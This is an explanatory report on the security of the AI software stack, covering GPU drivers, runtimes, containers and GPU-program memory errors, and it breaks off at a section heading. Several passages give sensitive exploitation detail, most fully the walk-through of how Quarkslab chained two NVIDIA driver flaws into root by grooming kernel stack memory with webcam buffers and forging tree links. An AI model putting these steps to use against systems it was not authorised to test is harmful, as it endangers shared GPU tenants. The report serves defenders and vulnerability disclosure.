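# Security of the AI software stack: GPU drivers, compilers and machine-learning middleware

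## What is the AI software stack, and who is meant to be kept apart from whom?

The AI software stack is the software between a machine-learning model and the chip that does its arithmetic. Engineers write and run models in a framework such as PyTorch, which is the top layer. The layers below it are, in order, compilers and libraries that supply code for the graphics processing unit (GPU), a runtime, a driver inside the operating system, and firmware on the GPU itself. Data centres add containers and virtual machines, which let many customers share one physical machine.

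Engineers built much of this software for speed, and for either one person at a workstation or colleagues who trusted each other on a research cluster. Cloud companies now rent out the same kind of GPU, with largely the same software, to tenants, who are customers that share hardware but should not see one another's data. Many tenants also run models and code that strangers wrote. The software must now also protect tenants from each other and from the strangers' code they run.

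Programmers use the word "kernel" for both a piece of code that runs on the GPU and the core of the operating system, so "GPU program" is a clearer name for the code on the GPU.

### Ordinary rights, kernel rights and page tables

On an operating system such as Linux, an ordinary program can access only its own memory and the files its user may open. The kernel has full rights over all memory and every device, and it enforces the limits on other software. It lets the administrator account, root, do almost anything. Privilege escalation means gaining rights that the system did not grant, whether root's or the kernel's.

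Page tables provide most of the separation between programs. A program uses virtual addresses, and a page table maps each one to a location in physical memory. A hardware component called the memory management unit does the lookup, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* explains. If a program's page table has no entry for a piece of memory, the program has no address with which to reach it. Anyone who can write to the page tables can therefore reach any memory, so only the kernel is allowed to change them.

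GPUs use the same arrangement. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that each process on an NVIDIA card has its own GPU address space and page tables, which a memory management unit on the card applies. The tables are stored in the GPU's own memory. Each entry holds a physical page number and flags that record, among other things, whether the page is read-only and whether it is in the GPU's memory or in the main memory of the host, the physical machine that contains the card. A GPU page table can therefore give access to the host's memory as well as the card's.

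### One multiplication, from Python to the chip

The PyTorch line `torch.matmul(a, b)` multiplies two matrices, here 1,000 by 1,000 and already in GPU memory. Red Hat's *Understanding ATen* (2026) traces this call. It passes from Python to compiled C++ code, which records the operation in case training later needs its gradient, and then to ATen, PyTorch's library for multi-dimensional arrays. ATen's dispatcher checks where the matrices are stored. Both are on a device that uses CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, so the dispatcher selects the CUDA implementation, which calls a multiplication function in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear algebra library. PyTorch supports more than 2,000 operations this way.

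On ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, the multiplication goes to hipBLAS, hipBLASLt or Composable Kernel. PyTorch's *torch.backends* (2020) includes a setting that lets users override the choice.

An AI compiler is an alternative to the ready-made library. PyTorch's *torch.compiler* (2023) describes two components that run when a programmer applies `torch.compile` to a model. TorchDynamo captures the model's operations as a graph, and TorchInductor turns the graph into fast code for the available hardware. For NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs, TorchInductor uses Triton, OpenAI's language and compiler for GPU programs. Other compilers, such as TVM or NVIDIA's TensorRT, can replace TorchInductor when the model is only being run, not trained. The compiler runs with ordinary privileges, but it determines what the finished model computes.

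Either way, the result is a GPU program, which the runtime library loads and starts in CUDA. *GHost in the Shell*, by Roh, Choi and colleagues, describes how the library copies the program into the card's memory, with the driver's help, and launches it. The library runs inside the PyTorch process, with the same memory and permissions. In ROCm, HIP has this role, with an interface that AMD modelled closely on CUDA, and it runs on top of the ROCr Runtime, as AMD's *ROCm runtimes and compilers* explains.

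The driver has two parts, one in user space and one in the kernel. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) observed both in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* by pausing the program each time it notified the GPU of new commands. The user-space part runs with ordinary privileges and handles most requests, translating CUDA calls into commands for the hardware. The kernel part handles work that needs the operating system's privileges, mainly mapping memory. Programs reach it mostly through ioctls, which are system calls that send commands to a device driver. On NVIDIA systems, the ioctls go to device files such as `/dev/nvidiactl`.

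An ioctl for every multiplication would be slow, and CUDA does without. During set-up the user-space half asks the kernel driver for a channel, which is a queue of commands to the GPU, and for a mapping of the necessary memory and registers into the program's own address space. From then on the submission goes like this:

1. The user-space half writes the commands for the multiplication into a buffer.
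2. It adds an eight-byte entry, with the buffer's address and length, to the channel's queue and moves a counter forward.
3. It writes the channel's number to a register called the doorbell.
4. The GPU fetches the entry, reads the commands and passes the work on to its compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors.

The operating system's kernel takes no part in any of these steps. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in *VUDA* that the GPU can hold channels of several programs in one scheduling group while each keeps its own page tables, so programs can share time on the card without sharing memory.

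AMD's design is much the same. *User Mode Queues*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a scheme in which a program creates a queue with an ioctl and the kernel driver validates the queue's description. The program then writes its commands directly to the queue and rings a doorbell. Firmware on the card decides when each queue runs.

The kernel driver makes its checks when it sets up a channel. After that, only the page tables it wrote earlier and the hardware that enforces them keep the channel's commands out of other users' memory, so a mistake made at set-up affects every command that follows.

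On the card, NVIDIA's GPU System Processor (GSP) runs trusted firmware that initialises the GPU and manages its resources. It is privileged as Lin and colleagues define the term, with powers equal to the kernel driver's, such as access to all GPU memory. The GPU program that does the multiplication runs on the same chip with the lowest privilege. AMD's cards have a security processor that checks each firmware image's signature before loading it and keeps the images in protected memory, where, according to *Core Driver Infrastructure*, the operating system and the driver cannot corrupt them.

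| Step | NVIDIA | AMD | Where it runs | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch | Ordinary rights | Open |
| AI compiler (optional) | TorchInductor, Triton | TorchInductor, Triton | Ordinary rights | Open |
| Vendor library | cuBLAS | hipBLAS, hipBLASLt, Composable Kernel | Ordinary rights; its GPU programs run on the GPU | NVIDIA closed, AMD open |
| Runtime | CUDA runtime | HIP | Ordinary rights | NVIDIA closed, AMD open |
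| User-space driver | libcuda | ROCr Runtime | Ordinary rights | NVIDIA closed, AMD open |
| Kernel driver | nvidia.ko, nvidia-uvm.ko | AMDGPU with KFD | Operating system kernel | Open (NVIDIA also ships a proprietary version) |
| Firmware | GSP firmware | Scheduling and security firmware | GPU, privileged | Closed |

NVIDIA published the source of its kernel modules in May 2022. According to its driver documentation, Blackwell and later GPUs work only with this open version, and the user-space components are the same with either version. Yan's group and Lin's group both modified the open driver to observe behaviour that NVIDIA had not documented, and an attacker can do the same on their own card.

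### When the GPU reaches into the host's memory

If the processor itself moved every number in a matrix to the GPU, the GPU would spend its time waiting. The card therefore has engines that read and write the host's memory on their own, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The processor's page tables do not restrict these accesses, and the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* describes a device's access to system memory as the greatest risk to the integrity of the whole system.

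The remedy is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device may read or write, much as the memory management unit does for programs. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the GPU sends the IOMMU a virtual address, the IOMMU walks the page tables and returns a physical address, and the GPU caches the result for later accesses. But the driver and the GPU exchange messages through host memory, and the IOMMU has to leave that memory open to the GPU. If the kernel driver doesn't check what it reads there, a compromised GPU can make it act on false data without accessing any forbidden address.

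Unified memory deliberately weakens the separation between GPU memory and process memory further. In traditional CUDA code, the programmer reserves memory on both the CPU and the GPU, copies the data to the GPU, runs the GPU program and copies the result back. With Unified Virtual Memory (UVM), the programmer requests memory through a special call, and both processors can then use the same address while the driver moves pages to wherever they are needed. Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM) drops the special call and lets the GPU program access any memory of the host process, including memory reserved in the usual way. Roh and colleagues report that HMM is on by default from version 535 of NVIDIA's open driver together with CUDA 12.2, given a recent enough Linux kernel, so it also removes the separation for applications whose developers never meant to use it.

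### Containers and virtual machines

A container is a program that runs with its own restricted view of files, processes and network. It starts from an image, a package with the program and everything it needs. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel. A virtual machine (the guest) imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, and a hypervisor on the host runs it. The processor enforces the separation by translating the addresses that the guest uses as physical addresses a second time, so that even the guest's kernel can reach only the memory the host assigned to it.

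The experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) needed safe containment, so they ran in virtual machines rather than containers, because containers share the host's kernel and one kernel flaw can be enough to escape. Code in a virtual machine can escape only through a flaw in the hypervisor or in something else the host offers the virtual machine.

A GPU complicates isolation for both containers and virtual machines. A container can use a GPU when the host exposes the GPU's device files to it, and the container's ioctls then go to the host's driver. A virtual machine may receive a whole GPU, or a share of one allocated by host software such as NVIDIA's vGPU manager.

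### The bugs, and how people number them

Many attacks on drivers exploit one of two kinds of programming error. In an out-of-bounds write, a program writes past the end of a piece of memory and overwrites whatever is next to it. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using memory it has already released, after an attacker has arranged for other data to be put there.

AMD's user queues are an example of the second. A queue refers to buffers in the program's GPU memory, and the program may try to unmap one of them while the queue is still running. The Linux kernel documentation requires the driver to track these buffers and refuse such requests. Without that check, the hardware could keep reading and writing a page that the system had since given to someone else.

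Errors like these in an ordinary program endanger that program and its user's data, but in the kernel they endanger the whole machine, because kernel code has rights over all of it.

Publicly known vulnerabilities receive identifiers under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, each containing a year and a serial number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates their severity from 0 to 10, with 7.0 and above counting as high and 9.0 and above as critical. These scores need careful interpretation for GPU drivers. Under CVSS version 3.1, a typical kernel flaw that gives an ordinary local user full control of the machine scores 7.8, while an otherwise identical flaw that works over a network scores 8.8. The local flaw scores lower because an attacker must first get access to the machine, but access to a rented GPU server may cost a few dollars an hour.

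### Where an attacker can start

The simplest case is a local program run by someone with an ordinary account and permission to use the GPU. That user should be able to compute with their own data and nothing else. The security boundary lies between ordinary user privileges and the kernel, and each ioctl crosses it.

Code on the GPU gives an attacker a narrower foothold. Roh and colleagues distinguish two ways to get it: feeding crafted input to a GPU program that has a memory error, or supplying a GPU program, for instance through WebGPU, which lets a web page run code on its visitor's graphics card. The GPU's page tables should confine that code to the data of the process that launched it. Ideally they would also block access to some of that process's data, because a browser or a model server holds much in memory that an untrusted GPU program should not read. HMM removes this boundary within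 the process.

Whoever creates a container image chooses its files and some of its settings, and the host acts on some of those settings while it prepares the container. On NVIDIA systems, for example, one environment variable controls which driver libraries the host places inside the container. The image's creator should control the inside of the container, but not the host's files or other containers.

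A tenant with a guest virtual machine has root and kernel rights by design, but only inside that guest. The boundary that protects the host and the other guests therefore has to lie outside it, in the hypervisor, the second level of address translation, the IOMMU and whatever host software shares out the GPU. Confidential computing aims to provide the opposite protection, of a guest's data from the host's operator.

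Someone can attack through a model file without having any access to the machine, as long as somebody there loads the file. Loading a model involves deserialization, the rebuilding of program objects from stored bytes, and some formats let those bytes trigger code. A model should be data, so opening the file should not let whoever made it run anything. Similarly, someone who sends a network request to a model server should get an answer without being able to execute code there or read other users' requests.

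Attackers can chain these. An attacker who runs code through a malicious model file or a crafted request has, in effect, a local program. On an AI server, that program can often access the GPU's device files, because the process it took over was using the GPU.

### One driver for everybody on the card

Most of these routes lead to the kernel driver. Local programs call it directly, and it sets up the page tables that confine GPU code. Containers use the host's driver. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can partition a card and give each container its own partition, but the containers still share one driver, as Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out. Virtual machines are a partial exception because each guest can have its own driver, but if several guests share a card, privileged software on the host has to serve them all.

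gVisor, a sandbox that stands between a container and the host's kernel, shows how hard it is to shield the GPU driver from attack. It handles most system calls itself, so the container can't reach flaws in the kernel's version of those calls. But gVisor does not reimplement NVIDIA's ioctls, whose layout can change with any driver release. Instead, it copies the parameters and forwards the call to the host, as gVisor's *GPU Support* explains. It limits the driver's exposure by making only three kinds of device file available and forwarding only the ioctls on a list for that driver version. However, a container can still reach a flaw in a permitted ioctl, and gVisor does not check the buffers that the GPU uses for DMA. Its developers therefore tell users to keep NVIDIA's driver up to date "with or without gVisor".

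The driver is also the same nearly everywhere. NVIDIA advertises that the driver in a desktop or laptop is the one that runs the most advanced AI workloads in the cloud. Someone with a gaming laptop can therefore study the code that separates tenants in a data centre, and the source is available for the kernel part. Some flaws, though, will be in features used only on personal computers or only in the cloud.

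## How can an ordinary program take over a machine through the GPU driver?

A program has to open the driver's device files to use the GPU, so the operating system has to let ordinary users open them. NVIDIA wrote the ioctls behind those files for its own closed libraries, which fill in the arguments correctly and make the calls in a sensible order. But the kernel driver can't tell whether a call came from those libraries. An attacker can send ioctls directly, with arguments and in combinations that the libraries would never produce, and the code that handles them runs with full rights over the machine.

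In 2025, the French security company Quarkslab found two flaws in NVIDIA's open kernel modules that, combined, let an ordinary program become root. It studied the main module (`nvidia.ko`) and the one for Unified Virtual Memory (`nvidia-uvm.ko`). NVIDIA has recommended the open modules for both consumer and server cards since 2024. Most of their ioctls accept calls from unprivileged users, and the published header files show how to make the calls without NVIDIA's libraries. Quarkslab's researchers found the flaws by probing the memory-management ioctls by hand.

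### A crash that leaves a pointer behind

The attack starts with CVE-2025-23300, a null-pointer fault. Most memory the driver allocates belongs to a particular GPU, and the driver's description of that memory includes a pointer to the GPU. The main module can also allocate "deviceless" memory, which belongs to no GPU, so its pointer is null, meaning it points to nothing. A program can use the Unified Virtual Memory module to map memory allocated by the main module. If that memory is deviceless, the driver follows the null pointer without checking it. The fault comes from combining two requests that are each legitimate.

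When such a fault occurs in kernel code, Linux logs the error, kills the task that caused it and, by default, keeps running. This response is called an oops. On its own, an oops would only crash the attacker's program and jam the driver, which disrupts other users but gives the attacker no new privileges.

The other flaw, CVE-2025-23280, turns the crash into a use-after-free. When the driver begins certain operations, it adds a record of the current thread to a tree that all threads share, and it removes the record when the operation ends. The record sits on the thread's kernel stack, the scratch memory that the kernel uses while it works for that thread. This is safe only if every operation finishes. The null-pointer fault causes an oops partway through, before the driver removes the record. The oops kills the thread, and modern Linux kernels then free its stack, but the record stays in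 the tree. The tree now points to memory that the kernel may reuse for something else, and the driver will follow that pointer the next time it uses the tree.

### From the stale pointer to root

To exploit the stale pointer, the attacker's program has to put memory it controls where the freed stack was. This was hard, partly because Linux allocates kernel stacks in a region for large blocks and doesn't reuse freed addresses there immediately. Nearly all published work on use-after-free attacks concerns a different allocator, for small objects. Quarkslab knew of only one earlier account that dealt with this region, by Brandon Azad. Since that account, Linux had also begun to shift the contents of each kernel stack by a random amount at every system call.

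Quarkslab's program started and ended large numbers of processes to arrange the memory region that holds kernel stacks, then filled the gap left by a freed stack with a buffer from the laptop's webcam. Linux's video system, which is unrelated to NVIDIA's driver, allocates some webcam buffers from the same region and lets the program that requests one read and write it. With the buffer in place, the program could edit part of the driver's tree.

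The program still needed to know where things were in kernel memory. Opening the GPU's device file was one of the few operations that still worked after the crash. Each time a program opens that file, the driver briefly adds a new record to the tree and links it to the stale one. The link is a kernel address, and it appeared in the webcam buffer, where the program could read it.

Quarkslab also used the tree to write to memory. The tree is self-balancing, so the driver rearranges the links between records after an insertion. Quarkslab built a fake tree in which this rearrangement would write a pointer at an address the program chose. The right address changed with every system call, so Quarkslab made the fake tree long enough to keep the driver busy while the program worked out the address and filled it in.

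The program overwrote a pointer to the kernel's record of a file it was opening, so that the pointer led to a record the program had written itself. That record included the table of functions that the kernel calls when a program uses the file. As a further defence, Linux loads its kernel at a random position at each boot, but there are only 512 possible positions, and the program could test guesses with an ordinary system call until one was right. It could then call kernel functions and read or write kernel memory. Quarkslab used this to change the program's credentials to root's and open a root shell.

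### A laptop result and what it means for servers

Quarkslab ran the attack on a Lenovo ThinkPad P14s with an NVIDIA T550 laptop GPU, under Ubuntu 24.04 with Linux 6.11. The driver was version 570.86.15, from Ubuntu's server package.

Parts of the attack would not work on a typical GPU server. A server rarely has a webcam, and some systems reserve video devices for a special group of users, so an attacker would need another source of large writable buffers. Another program can also spoil the memory layout by allocating kernel memory at the wrong moment. Quarkslab expects the exploit to fail on most systems under constant heavy load, which is how cloud companies like to run their GPUs. An operator would probably notice that most of the NVIDIA driver had stopped responding, because the thread that the kernel kills is holding several locks. Quarkslab thought the exploit could release the locks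 afterwards but did not try it. Some administrators also configure Linux to halt the whole machine after an oops, in which case the attacker can only cause a crash.

But these obstacles are specific to one exploit. The flaws were in code that servers also run, and an attacker with another way to refill the freed stack would not need the webcam. Quarkslab's test is good evidence that the two flaws can give an attacker full control of the kernel, but it doesn't reliably show how often an attack on a busy server would succeed.

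### A fix for one function

NVIDIA fixed both flaws in its October 2025 driver update. It fixed the null-pointer fault by adding a check that skips the steps that need a GPU when the memory has none. It fixed the stale pointer by writing a new function that keeps the thread record on the heap, so the record does not disappear with the stack. The source code calls this function a "new UAF-safe API" (UAF stands for use-after-free).

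However, Quarkslab noticed that apparently only the function from its own attack uses the new method. The driver's other operations still keep their records on the stack. Quarkslab had not tested them, but suspects that an oops in the middle of one would allow the same use-after-free. In August 2025 NVIDIA had told Quarkslab that fixing the null-pointer fault would make the use-after-free unreachable. That is true for this route, but the use-after-free would be reachable again if someone found another fault in the middle of an unconverted operation.

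Such faults are not rare. In May 2026 NVIDIA fixed two more flaws in Unified Virtual Memory on Linux. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that they could lead to denial of service without elevated permissions. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) also lists null-pointer faults among the causes of the 98 display-driver flaws in NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin. Someone would have to examine each fault to learn whether it only causes a crash or also leaves a stale pointer.

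NVIDIA might have taken longer to fix the flaws if Quarkslab had not set a deadline. Quarkslab reported them on 18 June 2025. In July NVIDIA could not reproduce them, and in August it planned the fixes for mid-January 2026 and asked Quarkslab to wait until then. Quarkslab agreed only to extend the usual 90-day deadline by 30 days, to 23 October. NVIDIA released the fixes on 9 October, three months earlier than planned, and Quarkslab published its account five days later.

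### AMD's unchecked writes

AMD's driver has had simpler errors. ROCm programs use KFD, the part of AMD's kernel driver that handles computing rather than graphics. KFD uses "events" to tell a program that something has happened on the GPU, and the program can supply the buffer that holds them. The function `kfd_event_page_set` prepares this buffer by filling the space needed for the maximum number of events, at eight bytes each, but it did so without checking the buffer's size. An unprivileged program could pass a buffer that was too small and make the kernel write past its end, according to *CVE-2026-43206* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

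This flaw reaches kernel memory directly, without crashing anything first. The attacker has less control than in Quarkslab's attack, though, because the function repeats a single byte value that the attacker can't choose. The effect of the overflow depends on what lies after the buffer in memory, so NVD describes the privilege escalation as potential. The severity settings that vuln.today lists for the flaw give a score of 7.8.

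A size check is enough to stop the overflow, but the fix took a long time to reach everyone. vuln.today lists corrected versions in eight Linux kernel series, going back to 5.10, which first came out in 2020. Red Hat's *Bug 2467156 (CVE-2026-43206)* (2026) dates from 6 May, and the company was still releasing updates for the flaw on 2 December.

In August 2026 another missing check turned up in the same event code. TuxCare's *CVE-2026-68259* (2026) describes an option that lets a program request an event with a particular number. The option exists for CRIU, a tool that saves a running program to disk so it can resume later, perhaps on another machine. The driver rejected negative numbers but not numbers above the limit. TuxCare gives this flaw a medium score of 6.6.

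AMD disclosed similar flaws in earlier bulletins. Its August 2025 bulletin (AMD, 2025) covers a heap overflow in its GPU driver (CVE-2024-36342, score 8.8), reported by the researcher Maher Azzouzi, and an out-of-bounds write in its Linux graphics driver (CVE-2025-0010, score 6.1). Both affected Instinct accelerators, AMD's data-centre GPUs. AMD had shipped the fixes for these accelerators four months before it announced the heap overflow and eight months before it announced the out-of-bounds write. Customers who updated promptly were protected early. The rest did not know they were missing a security fix, although anyone who compared versions of the open driver could have spotted it.

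AMD plans no fix for a low-severity out-of-bounds read flaw on several older Radeon cards, because it judged that a fix could make the driver unstable.

A February 2026 bulletin (AMD, 2026) lists a null-pointer fault in KFD's queue code (CVE-2025-21940), found by fuzzing, or automatically testing ioctls with malformed input. Its score is 5.5, on the assumption that an attacker can only cause a crash. That is a reasonable default for a null-pointer fault, and nothing indicates that it is wrong here, but Quarkslab's work shows that it depends on what the rest of the driver leaves behind after a crash.

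### One race, four attempts at a fix

The most reliable attack of 2026 used code in Linux itself. Drivers from several GPU makers share a framework called DRM (Direct Rendering Manager), whose memory manager, GEM, tracks buffers. A program refers to each buffer by a number called a handle. The kernel keeps a table linking handles to buffers and counts each buffer's handles so it can free the buffer when none remain.

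Linux 6.18 added an ioctl called GEM_CHANGE_HANDLE, which moves a buffer from one handle to another. According to Rankiteo's *AMD and Linux Kernel*, AMD needed it for CRIU, the tool also behind the unchecked event number. During the move, the buffer briefly had two entries in the handle table, but the count stayed at one. If a second thread closed the old handle at that moment, the count fell to zero and the kernel freed the buffer while the new handle still pointed to it. Any program can cause this use-after-free by racing two of its own threads.

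The Linux kernel project set out the preconditions in *CVE-2026-46215* (2026), its entry in the CVE system run by the US organisation MITRE. The attacker needs access to a render node, the device file that DRM provides for programs that compute or draw without controlling a screen. The ioctl required no further privilege. The attacker also controls both sides of the race and can repeat it indefinitely, so they will eventually win it.

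A researcher who goes by Cyberstan soon wrote an exploit that refilled the freed buffer with other kernel data, learned the kernel's position in memory and then altered the kernel's cached copy of the password file so that root no longer had a password. Rankiteo reports that it succeeded in 99 of 100 test boots and needed fewer than 100 tries at the race on average. Rankiteo is an aggregator and the tests ran on the researcher's own set-up, so the exact rate may not hold elsewhere, but it fits the kernel project's assessment that an attacker can win the race reliably. The exploit code is public. Unlike Quarkslab's attack, which needed a quiet machine and left the GPU driver jammed, this one does not begin with a crash.

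Puttimet Thammasaeng reported the flaw privately to the kernel's security team on 12 April 2026. The first repair appeared in Linux 6.18.32 and 7.0.9, and Rankiteo lists these as the fixed versions. They were not. The message that accompanies the fourth attempt, which NVD's *CVE-2026-53145* reproduces, goes through what went wrong:

1. The first patch was meant to blank the old handle's entry in the table before the move. But the variable named `handle` actually held the new handle, so the patch protected the wrong entry.
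2. The next patch added another block of code to correct this and left out the error handling.
3. A further patch applied a different correction inconsistently, because of the same confusion over the two handles.

The kernel's graphics test suite had no test for the ioctl, and AMD's quality-assurance staff had reported that the flaw was fixed. The developer who wrote the fourth patch moved the discussion to the public mailing list because "we're clearly not good enough to figure this out in private". The patch renames the variable and copies an established pattern from other ioctls, but its first version still mishandled an error. The developer therefore also disabled the ioctl until there are proper tests and the maintainers agree on a design.

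This last patch is in 6.18.36 and 7.0.13, and Rankiteo reports that Linux 7.1 also has the ioctl switched off. Someone who installed 6.18.32 because of the first announcement still had an exploitable kernel. Disabling the ioctl is a better fix than any of the corrections because programs can't race a call that no longer works, but the checkpointing feature loses a call it needed.

The original race has a severity score of 7.8, and the version that survived the first patch has 8.8 in MITRE's *CVE-2026-63885* (2026). The underlying error and its effect on the kernel are the same. The extra point comes from a judgement about scope, because the later assessment allows for an attacker who starts inside a browser's GPU process, an Android app or a container with GPU access, and so breaks out of a sandbox. The higher score is more realistic for anyone who rents out GPUs in containers.

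### NVIDIA's recent flaws by cause

Memory errors are the most familiar cause. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, the worst flaw in NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin was CVE-2026-24187, a use-after-free in the Linux driver that scored 8.8 and could allow privilege escalation and code execution. The same update fixed an out-of-bounds write in the Windows and Linux drivers, described in *CVE-2026-24193 (GCVE-0-2026-24193)* (2026) by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre.

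Races also occur in NVIDIA's own code. CVE-2026-24191 affects the Windows driver, and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24191 (GCVE-0-2026-24191)* (2026) classifies it as a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which the driver checks a value, the attacker changes it, and the driver then uses the changed value without checking it again. NVD's *CVE-2026-24198* describes a race on Linux that lets an "advanced attacker" leak sensitive memory.

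Missing or faulty permission checks can let an attacker take over the machine even if the driver handles memory correctly, because the driver carries out a request it should have refused. An exploit for such a flaw may not need to corrupt memory. It could then avoid the arranging and guessing that made Quarkslab's attack so fragile, and randomising the layout of kernel memory would not stop it. Two flaws from May 2026 are of this kind. CVE-2026-24190 (score 7.8) is a missing authorisation check in the Windows and Linux drivers that gives a user improper access to GPU resources, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190 (GCVE-0-2026-24190)* (2026). CVE-2026-24194 is a failure to preserve permissions in the Linux driver, according to stack.watch's *Privilege Escalation via Improper Permission in NVIDIA Display Driver (Linux)* (2026).

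The newest example is CVE-2026-65152, from NVIDIA's bulletin 5950 of December 2026. Schock (2026) explains in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* that the Linux driver checks authorisation incorrectly, so a local user with access to the GPU's device files can change read-only memory shared with the host. NVIDIA rates its severity at 8.8. The fixed versions are 580.196.11, 595.112.13 and 620.73.04 (620.70.10 for Tesla cards), and an update takes effect only after the administrator reloads the module or restarts the machine. NVIDIA credits the report to Eric Daniels of Modal, a company that sells GPU computing and so depends on this boundary. Schock also mentions NvRoot and ForgePtr, two flaws in the open kernel modules that researchers had published the month before.

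### What a two-sentence bulletin leaves out

In its two-sentence public description of CVE-2026-24190, NVIDIA states that a user "could cause improper access to GPU resources" and lists the possible consequences: denial of service, escalation of privileges, information disclosure, data tampering and code execution. NVIDIA gives the same list for CVE-2026-24191, CVE-2026-24193 and CVE-2026-24194, although one is a race condition, one a memory error and one a permissions problem. Because the list is the same for such different flaws, it is not much use for deciding which to fix first.

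The description omits details that an operator of shared GPUs would want: which ioctl is at fault, whether a container can reach it or a sandbox such as gVisor already blocks it, and whether "GPU resources" includes another tenant's memory.

The wording for CVE-2026-65152 is also ambiguous. Memory "shared with the host" could mean ordinary memory that the driver shares with the GPU, or memory that a virtual machine shares with the physical machine it runs on. The second would be much more serious for a cloud company, and NVIDIA does list its guest drivers for virtual GPUs as affected. GeForce cards are not in the bulletin's table, and Schock could not establish whether they are safe or were just left out. GCVE lists the vGPU manager among the products affected by CVE-2026-24187, but the phrase "use-after-free in the Linux driver" is not enough to tell whether a guest could use the flaw to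 attack the host.

There is little evidence about real attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of CVE-2026-24187 or CVE-2026-24190, though it judged that a successful attack with either would have a "total" technical impact. In June 2026 the forecasting system EPSS gave CVE-2026-24190 about a 0.2% chance of being exploited within 30 days. These findings are mildly reassuring, but outsiders can observe little of an attack that starts from a legitimate account on a rented server and ends in the server's kernel.

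Published version numbers for driver fixes are not always reliable. NVIDIA lists 596.36 as the first Windows driver in its newest series that fixes CVE-2026-24190, but NVD's machine-readable entry has 595.36, so a scanner that uses NVD's data could mark a vulnerable driver as safe. TechRadar advised Linux users to install 590.48.01 or newer, which matches none of the three fixed Linux versions in NVIDIA's record for this flaw.

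There is a case for keeping security bulletins short, because details help attackers as well as defenders and many customers take weeks to update. The case is weaker for NVIDIA's open kernel modules, because a determined attacker can compare the source code before and after a fix. When a release mixes the fix with other changes, the comparison takes effort, but less for an attacker, who needs to find only one useful change, than for an operator, who has to assess them all.

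Linux developers, by contrast, describe flaws in detail in their commit messages. The message for AMD's KFD flaw names the function, the missing check and who can reach it, and the messages for GEM_CHANGE_HANDLE also describe the failed repairs. Both administrators and attackers can use these details to tell whether a machine is exposed.

NVIDIA's October 2025 bulletin was unclear even to Quarkslab, which had found the flaws. It credited Quarkslab with finding the null-pointer fault but named nobody for CVE-2025-23280, so Quarkslab had to ask NVIDIA whether that entry was the use-after-free it had found or whether that flaw was still unfixed.

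## What can an attacker do with a memory error in GPU code?

GPU programs have memory errors separate from the driver's. Most programs for NVIDIA GPUs are in CUDA C++, which, like ordinary C++, does not check that a program stays inside the memory it reserved. An AI service runs these programs on its customers' input, so an attacker who finds an error may need only a customer account to trigger it.

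### How an overflow on a GPU differs from one on a CPU

A GPU program runs as thousands of threads at once, and each thread uses its own number to calculate which data to process. A mistake in that calculation is a common cause of overflows. NVIDIA's *Better Bug Detection* gives an example with an array of 512 elements and 1,024 threads, numbered from 0. Each thread should check that its number is less than 512, but the programmer wrote "less than or equal to", so thread 512 overwrites whatever lies just past the end of the array. The program still finishes normally and prints the right answer.

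On a CPU, a stray access often hits an address with no memory behind it, and the operating system stops the program at that instruction. GPUs often report errors late (Singh, Na and colleagues, *CuFuzz*, 2026), and many errors are never reported. An overflow can run from one valid buffer into the next. GPUs also lack two standard CPU defences: a rule that memory cannot be both writable and executable, and stack canaries, which are values next to a return address that change when an overflow overwrites them.

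The damage depends on where the overflow happens. Every thread can reach global memory, which holds large data such as a model's weights. Shared memory belongs to one block of threads. Local memory belongs to a single thread and holds the data for its function calls. A program can also reserve "pinned" memory on the host for the GPU to use directly, and an overflow there corrupts data in the host's main memory.

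For *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 149 small CUDA programs, each with one planted error, and ran them on three NVIDIA platforms. Of the 108 programs that read or wrote out of bounds, 104 changed or revealed data they should not have touched. The other four tried to access memory past the end of a whole local or shared memory space. The results were the same on all three platforms.

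Memcheck, the memory checker in NVIDIA's debugging tool Compute Sanitizer, caught only 14 of those 108 errors. It checks whether each address belongs to some live buffer, so it misses an overflow that lands in a neighbouring one. The tool scored 36% overall on the same laboratory's earlier set of 100 tests, in the CuFuzz paper, compared with 12.5% of the applicable tests in the new set. These percentages depend heavily on the mix of tests and don't measure what share of real bugs the tool would find.

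CUDA 13.1 added a compiler option that stores the start and end of the buffer with each pointer, which catches an overflow into a neighbouring buffer. NVIDIA intends the option for debugging only, because the extra code uses so many of the GPU's resources that some programs will not start. The option also doesn't yet support Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM), which lets a GPU program use any of its host process's memory.

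### Earlier attacks on the GPU program itself

Two studies from 2016 showed that an overflow in a CUDA program can overwrite a function pointer, the stored address of code that the program will run later. In 2020, Park and colleagues showed that corrupting GPU memory can make a deep-learning model no more accurate than random guessing.

Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, worked out how NVIDIA GPUs store return addresses and overwrote them. They could then make a GPU program run injected code, or chain together fragments of its existing code, a technique called return-oriented programming. Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert also triggered such a chain using only a program's input.

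Attacks on return addresses are harder than the number of return instructions suggests. The compiler may merge a function into its caller, which leaves no return to attack, or keep the return address in a register, where a memory error can't reach it. The attacker needs a program that saves the address to writable memory and later loads it back, and an overflow that can overwrite it in between. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *WARPGUARD*, found 1,343 returns in 77 compiled CUDA files, but no third-party code in which an attacker could demonstrably divert one. Attackers can also target function pointers, which several public CUDA projects keep in GPU memory.

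### From the GPU into the host process

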